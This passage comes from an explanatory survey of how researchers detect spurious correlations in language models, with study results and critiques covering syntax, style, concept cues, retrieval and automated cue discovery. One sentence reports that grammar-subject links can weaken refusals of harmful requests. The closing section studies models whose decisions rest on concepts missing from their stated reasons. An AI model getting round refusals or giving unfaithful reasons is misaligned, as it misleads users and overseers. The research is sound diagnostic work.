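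They tested both methods on six models with up to 12 billion parameters. One task was to judge whether a maths solution was correct, with the user's stated opinion as the shortcut, such as "I think this solution is correct". The other was to distinguish attorneys from paralegals, with gender as the shortcut. They fine-tuned the models on data in which the shortcut strongly predicted the label, then tested them on data in which that correlation was reversed. Each score is the chance that a model ranks a random example with the label above a random one without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

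| | Maths solutions | Occupations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original text only | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| Average with equal weights | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Average weighted by text probability | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Fine-tuned on balanced data instead | 0.69 | 0.94 |

Averaging did about as well as retraining on balanced data. In these runs, the model was fine-tuned on the whole text as well as the label, which makes the assumption behind the probability weights more plausible. When it was fine-tuned only on the label, equal weights did better than probability weights on occupations (0.95 against 0.81). Matton and colleagues therefore recommend equal weights unless checks on the model's outputs support using probability weights.

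The method requires the user to know the shortcut and all its values beforehand, so it can't help with a correlation that nobody has noticed. It also can't make a model understand content it never learned to understand. For example, the program that approves only formal proposals would approve one version of each proposal and reject the other. Its average would be 0.5 for each of the 1,000 proposals, which doesn't depend on formality but doesn't measure merit either.

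## Do surface edits reveal correlations carried by grammar, style or concepts?

The program that approves only formal proposals is hypothetical, so its perfect score on typos and synonyms shows only what could happen. Several groups have looked for the same effect in real models. Most planted a spurious correlation in the training data, so they knew which cue a model might have learned and could check what revealed it.

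### Sentence patterns linked to subjects

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) studies correlations between grammar and subject matter. It describes a sentence by its syntactic template, the sequence of its parts of speech. For example, "Where is Paris located?" has the template adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. If most training questions with this template ask about countries, a model may learn to name a country whenever a sentence has the template, whatever the words mean.

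To test this, they took pairs of names from Wikipedia, such as Paris and France, that are linked by one of 17 relations, such as country, genre or place of birth. They gave each relation its own template, but every template says only that the two things are connected, so its meaning does not reveal the relation. They then fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, an open model, on 21,606 sentences made from these templates and had each model complete five versions of each prompt.

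| Version | Example for the relation "country" | What changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with … | Nothing |
| Synonyms | Paris is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to … | The words |
| Antonyms | Paris is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with … | The words, and supposedly the meaning |
| Nonsense | Paris operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under … | The words and the meaning |
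| Paraphrase | One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between Paris and … | The words and the grammar |

The first four versions share a template. Synonyms and paraphrases are surface edits, while the nonsense version is a meaning-removing edit.

The decisive comparison uses a template from a different relation. For instance, the model has to complete "Paris" with "France" in a template that appeared with genres in training. The names are the same, and the sentence still indicates only that they are connected. The table gives the share of correct completions for the OLMo-2 models that were already instruction-tuned.

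| Model and template | Exact | Synonyms | Antonyms | Nonsense | Paraphrase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1B, own template | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| 1B, another relation's template | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 7B, own template | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| 7B, another relation's template | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| 13B, own template | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.84 |
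| 13B, another relation's template | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

The smallest model lost only 2 points when synonyms replaced words in the prompt, so it would have passed a synonym test. But its score fell from 0.93 on exact prompts to 0.42 when the template came from another relation. The synonym test could not reveal the model's dependence on grammar because the synonyms left the grammar unchanged.

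Paraphrases did change the grammar, but they exposed the problem clearly only in the 1B model, which scored 0.53, while the 13B model scored 0.84. But using another relation's template lowered the 13B model's performance on exact prompts by 54 points, slightly more than the 51-point drop for the 1B model. Testing with paraphrases alone would therefore have suggested that the larger model had mostly overcome the problem. A likely explanation is that the larger model can answer without the familiar template, which is all a paraphrase removes, but still follows another relation's template to a wrong answer.

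The antonym scores are less convincing than they look as evidence that the models ignored meaning. An antonym doesn't always reverse the meaning of a sentence. To "lack a detachment" from France is, if anything, to be attached to it. Even when the meaning is reversed, no other answer becomes correct, so "France" is still a sensible guess.

The paper's best-known example is "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", to which a model still answered "France". Such answers were not typical of this experiment, where no model scored above 0.28 on random words, although Zewe's MIT News article about the study reports that models often answered correctly even when the question was complete nonsense. The low scores suggest that the models had not learned the sequence of parts of speech alone, because the nonsense prompts preserve it exactly. They may have learned it together with small words such as "is", "to"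 and "with", most of which survive in the synonym and antonym versions.

The design also made the correlation unusually strong. Since every sentence connected two things without specifying how, the template was the main clue to which relation the model should complete. Given the French department Tarn-et-Garonne in a template that had been paired with *kinds* of thing in training, one model answered "river" instead of "France", a false answer of the expected type. The experiment is good evidence that models readily use grammar as a cue and that synonym tests miss this, but it is much weaker evidence about how often ordinary training creates a harmful link.

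### Tests on existing models

Shaib and colleagues therefore also tested finished models, without planting any correlations. They used tasks from FlanV2, a training collection that puts many examples into a fixed set of templates. For each example, they separated the templates that the model answered correctly from those it did not, and treated the second group as belonging to another subject. Then they reworded both groups. On a tweet sentiment task, the scores with synonyms were as follows.

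| Model | Templates it had answered correctly | Other templates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.36 |

These gaps are hard to interpret because of how the groups were formed. A model that has failed with a template will probably fail again when a few words in it change, whether the cause is the grammar, a confusing instruction or a difficult tweet. Even a model that had learned no link between grammar and subject would show some gap. Only OLMo-2 is known to have trained on this data, and Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative.

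Another objection is that a model may simply have memorised that Paris goes with France, and so would answer almost any prompt containing "Paris" correctly. Shaib and colleagues reply that such a model would do equally well with every template. In the planted experiment, the OLMo-2 models did far worse when the same names appeared in another relation's template, so memorisation can't be the whole explanation there.

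Llama 4 Maverick's results on a natural language inference task do fit the objection. It scored 0.84 with synonyms in the first group of templates and 0.81 in the second, and its paraphrase scores were 0.72 and 0.73. But on tweets its antonym scores were 0.67 and 0.22, which memory would not explain. Its tweet scores are all close to multiples of a sixth or a ninth, so they may come from only a handful of prompts.

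Shaib and colleagues also found that learned links between grammar and subject can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests. They did not test reasoning models or any remedy, but Zewe reports that they hope to study adding more varied sentence structures to the training data. *CausalFlip* (2026), a benchmark of questions about cause and effect, takes a similar precaution. It pairs questions so that a model relying on similarity in meaning should answer wrongly. Because models could still exploit patterns in the phrasing, it also mixes direct questions with statements that the model must judge as correct or not.

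Real training data contains links between the form of a question and the response. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) reports that the open model Tülu 3 tends to write "I hope it is correct" when it answers maths problems in two parts. The phrase appeared in training examples of that kind, and models trained on the same examples without the phrase never used it. This correlation does little harm, but a perturbation benchmark that only counts right answers would never detect it.

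### Seven planted correlations

Grammar is one of many properties that survive a change of words. For *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou and colleagues sorted such cues into three classes and planted seven of them in training data:

- *Occurrence* covers the presence of particular words. The cue was either the word "honestly", any of 15 similar phrases such as "frankly speaking", or an opening sentence that named a country or a city as the place of writing.
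- *Style* covers how a text is written. Llama 2-70B rewrote texts in a formal or casual register, or in the manner of Shakespeare or Hemingway.
- *Concept* covers what a text discusses. The task was to predict a beer's rating for palate, meaning how it feels in the mouth. One cue was whether the text also discussed the beer's aroma or its appearance. The other was the opinion of the aroma, which always matched the palate rating in training.

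One task for the first two classes was to label online comments as neutral, amused, joyful or excited. "Honestly" appeared in none of the neutral training comments, a third of the amused ones, two thirds of the joyful ones and all of the excited ones. Zhou and colleagues then tested each model on new comments with the same pattern and on comments with the pattern reversed. A model that ignored the cue would do equally well on both.

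The table shows how many points out of 100 each model lost when the pattern was reversed. The score averages over the labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones.

| Planted cue | BERT | Llama 2-7B | Llama 2-13B | Llama 3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Honestly" | 48 | 32 | 11 | 23 |
| Any of 15 similar phrases | 34 | 8 | 2 | 19 |
| Country or city | 43 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Formal or casual | 49 | 36 | 36 | 31 |
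| Shakespeare or Hemingway | 45 | 31 | 34 | 37 |
| Aroma or appearance discussed | 13 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Opinion of the aroma | 21 | 3 | 9 | 23 |

BERT relied on all seven cues. The larger models were barely affected by countries and cities but relied heavily on style, which no spelling check or word list would reveal. Results were less consistent on restaurant reviews, where Llama 2-7B lost no more than 6 points on any cue but Llama 2-13B lost 56 on "honestly" alone. Larger models were not reliably more robust, and such a large difference between two related models suggests that the results depend a lot on the details of training.

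The country and city cue shows that a test can edit the right words and still miss the correlation. BERT lost 43 points even though the names in the test data did not appear in the training data, so it had evidently learned something about countries and cities in general. Replacing "Austria" with "Vienna" would therefore have changed the cue, but replacing it with another country, such as "Peru", would not.

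Zhou and colleagues also used SHAP, which estimates how much each token contributes to a prediction. In a sample of 100 restaurant reviews, "honestly" raised BERT's score for the top rating by 1.58 on average, while tokens from country names raised it by only 0.19. But BERT lost 33 points on restaurant reviews when the countries and cities were reversed, slightly more than the 31 points it lost when "honestly" was reversed. A word-by-word analysis can therefore understate the importance of a cue that is spread across many different words.

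Three training methods designed to resist shortcuts did not solve the problem. One of them, A2R, is meant to predict from only the sentences that justify the label. On restaurant reviews, its score fell by less than a point when the shortcut was a country or city, probably because it could discard the one sentence that mentioned it. But its score fell by 32 points when the shortcut was register and 36 when it was author, compared with 22 and 33 for BERT. A review's formality is spread across its sentences, so A2R can't remove it by discarding some of them.

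These correlations were much stronger than most natural ones, and the losses usually shrank when Zhou and colleagues weakened them. They also acknowledge that rewriting a text may change its correct label, especially for middling reviews. The label could easily change in the same way when a language model makes an excited comment formal.

A stronger spurious correlation doesn't always reduce accuracy more. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted cues, such as an irrelevant date in the preferred answers, in either 10% or 90% of the training examples for Llama models. Accuracy on new questions was often lower at 90% than at 10%, but in some of the maths tasks it stayed about the same or rose slightly.

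### Concepts in ordinary reviews

In the 2023 work that includes the complaint about a Thai steak, Zhou and colleagues (a different group) began with unaltered reviews. Their measure compares a model's accuracy on texts that mention a concept with its accuracy on texts that don't, separately for each label:

bias = (*A*₁ with − *A*₁ without) − (*A*₀ with − *A*₀ without),

where *A*₁ is accuracy on positive texts and *A*₀ accuracy on negative ones. Suppose a model correctly labels 95% of positive reviews that mention music and 90% of those that don't. Among negative reviews, it gets 84% right with music and 91% without. The bias is 5 − (−7) = 12 points, which means that music pushes the model towards "positive". Like the checks that Veitch and colleagues proposed, this measure needs no edited texts.

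With equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, the same model would be right about 89.5% of the time with music and 90.5% without, so its accuracy would hardly reveal the bias. Zhou and colleagues found nearly the same pattern in DistilBERT, a small relative of BERT, after training it on ordinary film reviews. Its bias for music was 12.1 points, but its accuracy on balanced sets of reviews with and without music differed by less than 3 points.

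Making the training data more one-sided usually increased the bias. In one set of restaurant reviews, the bias for food rose from −0.7 to 14.9 points when all the remaining training reviews that mentioned food were positive. GPT-3.5, which saw only eight examples in its prompt, was less affected. Its bias for food on the same reviews rose from 0.7 to 3.2 points when every example that mentioned food was positive.

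Some of the measured bias may not come from a shortcut. In shoe reviews, DistilBERT and GPT-3.5 both had a bias of 11.6 points for mentions of style, although GPT-3.5 was given balanced examples and was not trained on those reviews. Zhou and colleagues attribute bias that remains with balanced examples to correlations inside the model. But positive reviews that mention style may be easier to recognise as positive, in which case any model would show a gap. Adding or removing the mention of style in the same review would separate the two explanations.

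Zhou and colleagues wrote edits of that kind with ChatGPT's help, but used them as training data. For instance, they added a sentence about a small café to a disappointed visitor's review of a zoo, which gave the model a negative text that mentions food. Across eight concepts, such additions lowered the average bias from 4.9 to 2.7 points.

They also tried masking the ten words most closely associated with each concept. This lowered the average only to about 4.4 points, and the bias for colour rose from 1.4 to 5.9. They conclude that a concept-level shortcut is more than a shortcut on a few words. That is probably right, but masking only ten words was a weak test. Their measure of association favours rare words, and the list for shoe size includes "9m", "8w" and "105", so the masking would have left many ordinary remarks about size in place.

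### Retrieved documents

Many systems give a language model documents from a search engine to answer questions from. Two web pages can contain the same fact in very different forms, so *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) edits the documents but not the questions. It changes the style, the source, the order of sentences, the format, or details such as the date and web address. For rewritten documents, another language model checks that the old and new versions imply each other, and a simple search confirms that the answer is still there.

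The table shows results for Mistral-7B on questions that it could also answer without a document, when the document contained the answer.

| Change to the document | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Accuracy before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simpler language | 7.7% | 7.3% | 73.0%, 73.4% |
| More academic language | 6.5% | 6.1% | 73.0%, 73.5% |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 6.5% | 5.9% | 71.8%, 72.4% |
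| Sentences in reverse order | 5.2% | 5.4% | 69.9%, 69.7% |
| JSON, a data format | 3.5% | 8.0% | 70.8%, 66.4% |
| HTML, the format of web pages | 3.7% | 9.3% | 70.8%, 65.2% |

Simpler language changed whether the model was right on 15% of the questions, but its accuracy rose by less than half a point.

Yang and colleagues' results mostly show brittleness, although they call these features spurious. If the model had learned a bias against simple language, simplifying documents should have done more harm than good, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Ordinary paraphrases, which serve as a baseline here as in the study of patients' gender in medical questions, changed the outcome for 12.4% of the questions, compared with 12.6% for academic language and 15.0% for simple language. Most of the effect of style therefore seems to come from the rewording itself. HTML and JSON do have a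 consistently negative effect, but this may be only because the extra symbols make a document harder to read.

Surface edits also affected larger models. For a shorter benchmark, Yang and colleagues selected documents on which both of their small models had been unstable. When these documents were edited to appear to come from Twitter, GPT-4o's answers stayed correct or stayed incorrect in 89% of cases. After changes of style, DeepSeek-V3 was stable in 96.5% of cases, but DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on it, was stable in only 84.5%. Random variation between runs may explain part of that difference, so it is weak evidence that reasoning makes a model more sensitive to style.

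### Consistent answers that are false

People often check a doubtful answer by asking the model again, since a guess may change. This check fails if a spurious correlation leads to the same guess every time.

*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the computer scientist Sarita Adve, who was elected to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in 2020. When asked which academic society had elected her that year, a model named the Association for Computing Machinery. On Wikipedia, the Association overlaps with the term "computer scientist" about eight times as strongly as the Academy does, so the model may have based its answer on her profession rather than on what it had learned about her.

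To study the effect in a controlled setting, the researchers invented 20,000 people with names, birthplaces, employers and other details. With probability *ρ*, a person's surname determined a detail such as the birthplace, and otherwise the detail was random, so a higher *ρ* meant a stronger correlation. They trained small models on some of these people, then asked the models about people absent from the training data, created for example by changing a known person's middle name. Detection methods had to use a model's confidence or internal activations to distinguish facts it had learned from answers it had made up.

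Some methods worked well when *ρ* was zero, but most did badly when it was 0.9. Training the models to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also became less effective. With a strong correlation, the models more often invented details about unfamiliar people and more often refused questions about familiar ones. Models with a billion parameters did no better than much smaller ones.

The models' confidence was partly justified. When *ρ* is 0.9, a guess based on the surname would be right for at least nine in ten new people drawn from the same invented population. Wang and colleagues prove a related result for a simplified mathematical model in which the label is 99% predictable in some regions of the data and a coin flip elsewhere. Under certain assumptions, a method that fits every training example and still predicts well will be highly confident about new cases in the predictable regions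 and nearly undecided elsewhere. We therefore can't use confidence to tell whether a language model has learned a fact or made a good guess, or to identify exceptions to the correlation.

Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They asked each question ten times and measured how often the most common answer came up. Because *ρ* is unknown for real training data, they used a stand-in: how strongly the things named in the question and the answer overlap in Wikipedia articles. When the overlap was greater, the models gave the same answer more often and rated their own confidence higher. The researchers report that this held even for false answers. For two open-weight models, most detection methods did barely better than chance on the questions with the greatest overlap.

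Wikipedia overlap is an imperfect proxy because it doesn't distinguish misleading associations from useful ones; two things may appear together because they really are connected. The surname experiment is better evidence of the cause, while the SimpleQA results better show that the problem affects large models.

None of these checks involved rewording the question. Rewording would probably not have helped with surnames, because every version of the question has to name the person, but it might help when the phrasing itself is the cue. Wang and colleagues also linked a particular question template to questions about people's professions, and most detection methods again did worse as the correlation grew stronger. Asking those questions with several templates would have varied the cue, although nobody tested whether this would have changed the false answers.

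### Which edits exposed which correlations

The table lists the planted or measured correlations alongside the methods relevant to them. Where the researchers did not run an edit, the entry is inferred from their results.

| Correlation | What missed it, or probably would | What exposed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence pattern and subject | Synonyms, and to a large extent paraphrases at 13B | Another relation's sentence pattern, and paraphrases at 1B |
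| Country or city and label | Swapping one country for another (implied) | Test data with the link reversed |
| Register or author and label | Synonyms that keep the tone (implied) | Test data with the link reversed |
| Topic and sentiment | Overall accuracy | Accuracy with and without the topic, compared within each label |
| Surname and birthplace | Confidence-based checks, and rewording the question (implied) | Questions about people who were not in the training data |

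Only Shaib and colleagues compared ordinary surface edits with a targeted edit on the same model, so the direct evidence that surface edits miss correlations carried by grammar, style or concepts comes from their study alone. None of these experiments tested typos, so the claim that typos also miss them rests only on the formal argument.

Paraphrasing is the most promising of the usual edits because it can change grammar and tone, but its results depend on what the paraphrase changes. A formal text may stay formal after an instruction to "rephrase this". Otmakhova and colleagues' casual rewrites and passives are better suited to the purpose because each changes a specific property. Even then, a model can pass when the cue is removed and fail when the cue accompanies the wrong answer, as OLMo-2 13B did. A test for a suspected correlation should therefore include the latter case.

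## Can tests find spurious correlations that nobody listed in advance?

Most of the tests described so far depend on somebody suspecting the right cue, such as gender or a sentence pattern. Several groups have tried to automate this step with programs that flag features of the text that might be spurious. The text is then edited to check whether a model relies on them. The simplest methods flag single words, while others flag patterns across two sentences or concepts such as formality.

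### Suspicious words

The classifier that misjudged a review because of the name "Spielberg" comes from an early method of this kind, which Wang and colleagues published in 2022. It searches for suspicious words in three steps:

1. Rank the words by how much attention BERT pays to them when it makes its prediction. Attention scores are weights inside the model that control how much each word contributes to the result. Very rare words get a lower rank because their scores are unreliable.
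2. Compare the rankings from two collections of reviews. "Great" is important everywhere, but "burgers" is important only in restaurant reviews, so "burgers" stays on the list.
3. Replace each remaining word with synonyms or related terms, and keep it on the list if the model's accuracy changes enough. The aim is to remove words like "delicious", which matter only for restaurants but are a good reason for the verdict.

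Human raters then judged whether each word determined the sentiment of the sentences it appeared in. The table shows the share of the top 50 words that raters judged did not determine sentiment.

| Reviews | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Films | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Kitchen products | 78% | 100% | 100% |

The raters judged only the words, so these figures don't show how often BERT relied on them. A second experiment tested the method on a known spurious correlation. Earlier researchers had removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from a set of biographies, so that gender predicted the job. The method's top 50 words included nine of the 12 gendered words that a sound classifier should ignore.

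In the third step, Wang and colleagues expect that replacing a word with a synonym will change the prediction if the word was a shortcut. This assumption is doubtful because a model may also change its answer when it doesn't recognise the synonym, as in the earlier example of "delight" and "hoot". They also acknowledge that attention scores may not reflect how a model works.

Chen, Besenk and colleagues (2026) developed the idea further in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* by having a language model write the edits. Metamorphic testing in software engineering means checking how a program's outputs compare across related inputs, which helps when nobody knows the right output for each input. CheckList's invariance tests are an example.

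The test masked each word in turn, much as a search attack does, to find the one that most influenced a prediction. A language model then removed that word or replaced it with a weaker one. In another version, the language model added a distracting word instead. Two automatic checks discarded edits that changed the meaning or read badly. The models tested were small classifiers of film reviews, news topics and software issue reports.

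The failures pointed to cues that nobody had listed. One classifier changed its predicted topic for a headline on European stocks when "(AFP)", the name of a news agency, was removed. Another often misclassified issue reports without the word "bug", even if the text still described an error. The agency name is clearly a shortcut. It is harder to say whether "bug" is one, because a user who writes the word is usually reporting a bug.

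Chen, Besenk and colleagues report 2.30 times as many verified failures as with simpler methods, but most of that gain comes from better editing rather than the explanations. On average, 3.70% of the language model's edits led to a verified failure, compared with about 1.6% of rule-based edits such as deleting a word. Targeting the most influential word instead of a random one raised the rate for removals and replacements only from 3.91% to 4.63%, and made no reliable difference when the model added words.

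Checking the edits made a much larger difference. Deleting the most influential word changed DistilBERT's prediction on 17.57% of film reviews before the checks and 1.71% after. Some edits that passed were still questionable. For example, "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective" passed as equivalent to "It provides a fresh perspective". Human raters found 74% of the language model's removals and replacements both natural and faithful to the label, compared with 19% of plain deletions.

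### Patterns written as code

A model that treats overlapping words as a sign of entailment doesn't depend on any one word, so a list of suspicious words would miss the problem. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had GPT-4o propose patterns as short rules in code, which can run on any text and always give the same result. One rule returns "true" if a premise and a hypothesis share more than two words.

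They applied their method to BERT and RoBERTa models trained on MNLI:

1. *Propose.* GPT-4o reads 5,000 sentence pairs in batches of 40 and suggests up to five patterns per batch. It doesn't see the labels.
2. *Repair.* A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether each rule does what its description says, and GPT-4o rewrites the faulty ones. The program also merges near-duplicates.
3. *Filter.* A statistical test checks whether each pattern is more common with one label than with the others, with a correction for the number of tests. The association has to appear in 70% of the pairs and again in the remaining 30%. The program keeps the ten patterns with the best combination of strength, frequency and precision.
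4. *Screen.* The program looks at pairs that contain a pattern but have a different label from the one it suggests. A model that relies on the pattern should still predict the suggested label unusually often.
5. *Edit.* GPT-4o rewrites pairs so that the rule returns "false" but the correct label stays the same. The rule itself confirms the removal. Qwen3-32B then labels the new pair without knowing the original label.
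6. *Measure.* The program compares the model's confidence before and after the edit.

The last step uses the average shift

Δ*p* = average of [ *p*(*y* | edited pair) − *p*(*y* | original pair) ],

where *y* is the label linked to the pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava count a pattern as a confirmed shortcut if removing it lowers the model's confidence by more than 3 percentage points and the result is statistically significant.

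| Stage | Patterns left |
| --- | --- |
| Proposed by GPT-4o | 625 |
| After removing obvious duplicates | 395 |
| After checking and repairing the code | 301 |
| After merging rules that pick out similar pairs | 172 |
| After the statistical filter | 10 |
| Confirmed for BERT | 9 |
| Confirmed for RoBERTa | 6 |

### Why the link between "never" and contradiction is not proof

Ravuru and Srivastava use the word "never" to explain why the last two steps are necessary. They give its odds ratio for contradiction in MNLI as 2.86, but in their detailed results this figure is for a list of 21 negation words that includes "never". The table below, reconstructed from the rates they report, shows roughly what an odds ratio of 2.86 means for 3,000 pairs split equally between the three labels.

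| Hypothesis | Contradiction | Entailment or neutral |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contains a negation word | 316 | 280 |
| Contains none | 684 | 1,720 |

The odds of contradiction are 316 to 280 with a negation word and 684 to 1,720 without one. Dividing the first by the second gives

(316/280) / (684/1,720) ≈ 2.8.

The odds ratio is calculated without a model, so it would be the same even if BERT had learned to compare the two sentences properly and did not give negation too much weight. To find out whether BERT depends on the pattern, we have to change the text and see how its predictions change. Both models did depend on it, and removing the negation words lowered confidence in contradiction by an average of 7.9 points.

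In the full results, the strength of a correlation does not reliably predict whether a model uses it. The shifts in the table appear to be BERT's, and the pairs are the ones in the final test.

| Pattern | Suggested label | Odds ratio | Pairs | Shift (points) | Confirmed for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise and "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |
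| Opposite absolute words in the two sentences | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | Both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise and "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
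| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise and "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | BERT |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
| Overlap of more than half the words | Entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | Both |
| Shared words make up over 40% of all words | Entailment | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 | Both |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |

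The test did not confirm that either model uses the pattern with the highest odds ratio. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that the models probably don't use it, but the evidence for this is weak. The test had only 27 pairs, and the average shift was almost as large as for ordinary negation. By their own estimate, a test of that size had only about a one in three chance of detecting such an effect.

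The same problem affects the comparison between models. The four patterns not confirmed for RoBERTa are the four with the fewest pairs. For one of them, which involves "no" or "none" in the hypothesis, RoBERTa's confidence barely moved, which is decent evidence that it doesn't use the pattern. For the other three, its confidence fell, but not by enough to rule out chance.

### What the edits removed

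The nine confirmed patterns amount to fewer than nine separate shortcuts, because three of them measure word overlap and most of the others involve negation or absolute words. When several patterns occur in the same pair, GPT-4o removes them together, so the whole shift counts toward each one. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore call the shift an upper limit on what any one pattern contributes.

In one example, the hypothesis contradicts a premise about temples in Nepal. The original hypothesis denies that Hindu or Buddhist temples there can be pagodas, "because no one knows this construction style". In the edited version, the temples "cannot use the pagoda form because this construction style is unknown". The edit was counted as removing four patterns, including negation. "Cannot" is also a negation, but it passed the check because the list of 21 negation words includes "can't" and not "cannot".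 The rule therefore tests whether a model depends on the listed words, not whether it depends on negation in general.

The edit may also make the contradiction harder to recognise, so even a model without shortcuts could reasonably become less confident. A paraphrase baseline, which Yang and colleagues used to study gender in medical questions, would help separate that loss of confidence from the effect of a shortcut.

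A human reviewer checked 50 of the NLI edits and found that 45 kept the correct label.

### Sentiment, insults and HANS

As Ravuru and Srivastava expected, the method confirmed no spurious correlations in film reviews. The statistical filter selected ten patterns in each of two review collections, nearly all of them lists of words such as "excellent" or "terrible". Five patterns in one collection and eight in the other appeared in enough reviews to test. Removing these 13 patterns changed BERT's confidence by less than 1 point on average.

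They take this as a sign that the test can distinguish shortcuts from genuine evidence, since words of praise are real evidence that a review is positive. A simpler explanation is that the edited reviews still expressed the same opinion in other words, and BERT could still detect it. The result also doesn't rule out that BERT uses shortcuts on film reviews, because the final test covered patterns in opinion words and never tested a director's name or the film's topic.

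Results on toxic online comments also cast doubt on their explanation. The pattern with the largest effect was the use of insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing these insults, along with any other patterns in the comment, lowered BERT's confidence that the comment was toxic by 67 points. But insults are a good reason to call a comment toxic. The edits can show that a model uses a pattern, but deciding whether the pattern is spurious requires knowledge of the task, as Eisenstein argued.

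Other patterns in the comments were more plausible shortcuts. Six of the ten included words for religious, racial or sexual identities, although GPT-4o had no list of the groups that concerned the dataset's creators. When Ravuru and Srivastava used the patterns to rebalance part of BERT's training, its accuracy on the group of comments it handled worst rose from 59.0% to 71.8%. Earlier researchers had reached 70.1% with hand-assigned group labels.

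The confirmed NLI patterns also helped in training. In the most successful method, a small auxiliary model predicts the label using only the patterns present. BERT trains alongside it and gains little from learning what the patterns already predict. Pairs that go against the patterns also get extra weight. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 52.4%, barely above chance, to 65.0%, while its accuracy on MNLI fell by about a point. RoBERTa started at 74.5% on HANS and gained about 4 points.

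A much simpler way of proposing cues achieved most of this improvement. Ravuru and Srivastava picked ten words by their statistical association with the labels and used them in a slightly simpler version of the training method. BERT then scored 60.5% on HANS in a single run, compared with an average of 63.8% over three runs with the UNMASK patterns.

### Changing a whole concept

Every UNMASK pattern must be a rule that a computer can check in the text. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that this excludes topic and style. For example, no short rule can determine whether a letter is formal, but a language model can rewrite the letter in a formal or casual tone.

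*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) uses such rewrites to look for concepts that influence a model's decisions but are missing from the reasons it gives. The paper calls these *unverbalized biases*, where "bias" means any systematic effect on decisions, fair or unfair.

Let *x*⁺ be a version of an application that strengthens a concept and *x*⁻ one that weakens or reverses it. Let *n*₊ be the number of applications for which the model accepts only *x*⁺, and *n*₋ the number for which it accepts only *x*⁻. A concept is an unverbalized bias if it meets two conditions:

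- *n*₊ and *n*₋ differ by more than chance would explain.
- When the two decisions differ, the model cites the concept as a reason in at most 30% of its responses.

The first condition uses McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results. In its simplest form, the test statistic is

(*n*₊ − *n*₋)² / (*n*₊ + *n*₋).

Suppose a model judges 1,000 pairs of loan applications, each with a formal and a casual version. It approves only the formal version in 60 pairs and only the casual version in 30. Formality raises the approval rate by 3 percentage points, and the statistic is 30² / 90 = 10. If formality had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise about 0.16% of the time, which normally counts as strong evidence.

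But if researchers test 100 concepts that have no effect, about five will pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of concepts. With 100 concepts, the threshold is 0.05%, and formality does not pass. If the split had been 70 to 30, the statistic would have been 16, with a p-value of about 0.006%, and formality would have passed.

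This test handles random variation well. The models in the study answered each version only once, with some randomness in their wording, so some decisions would have changed even between identical applications. These changes should go in both directions about equally often and cancel out in *n*₊ − *n*₋. If a test only counted changed answers, they would look like an effect.

OpenAI's o3 model proposes the concepts, so the researchers do not have to supply them. It reads 30 sample applications, without seeing the tested model's decisions, and suggests concepts that might influence a biased reader. A second language model writes the paired versions, and a third rejects concepts whose edits change too much else. This check removed 42% of the candidates. The remaining concepts go through several rounds of testing on growing samples, and the program drops those that the tested model openly cites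 or that have little chance of reaching significance.

### Hidden influences on loans, jobs and admissions

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models from 2025: GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and two sizes of Gemma 3. The models decided whether to interview job applicants (1,336 CVs), approve loans (2,500 applications) and admit students to university (1,500 applications).

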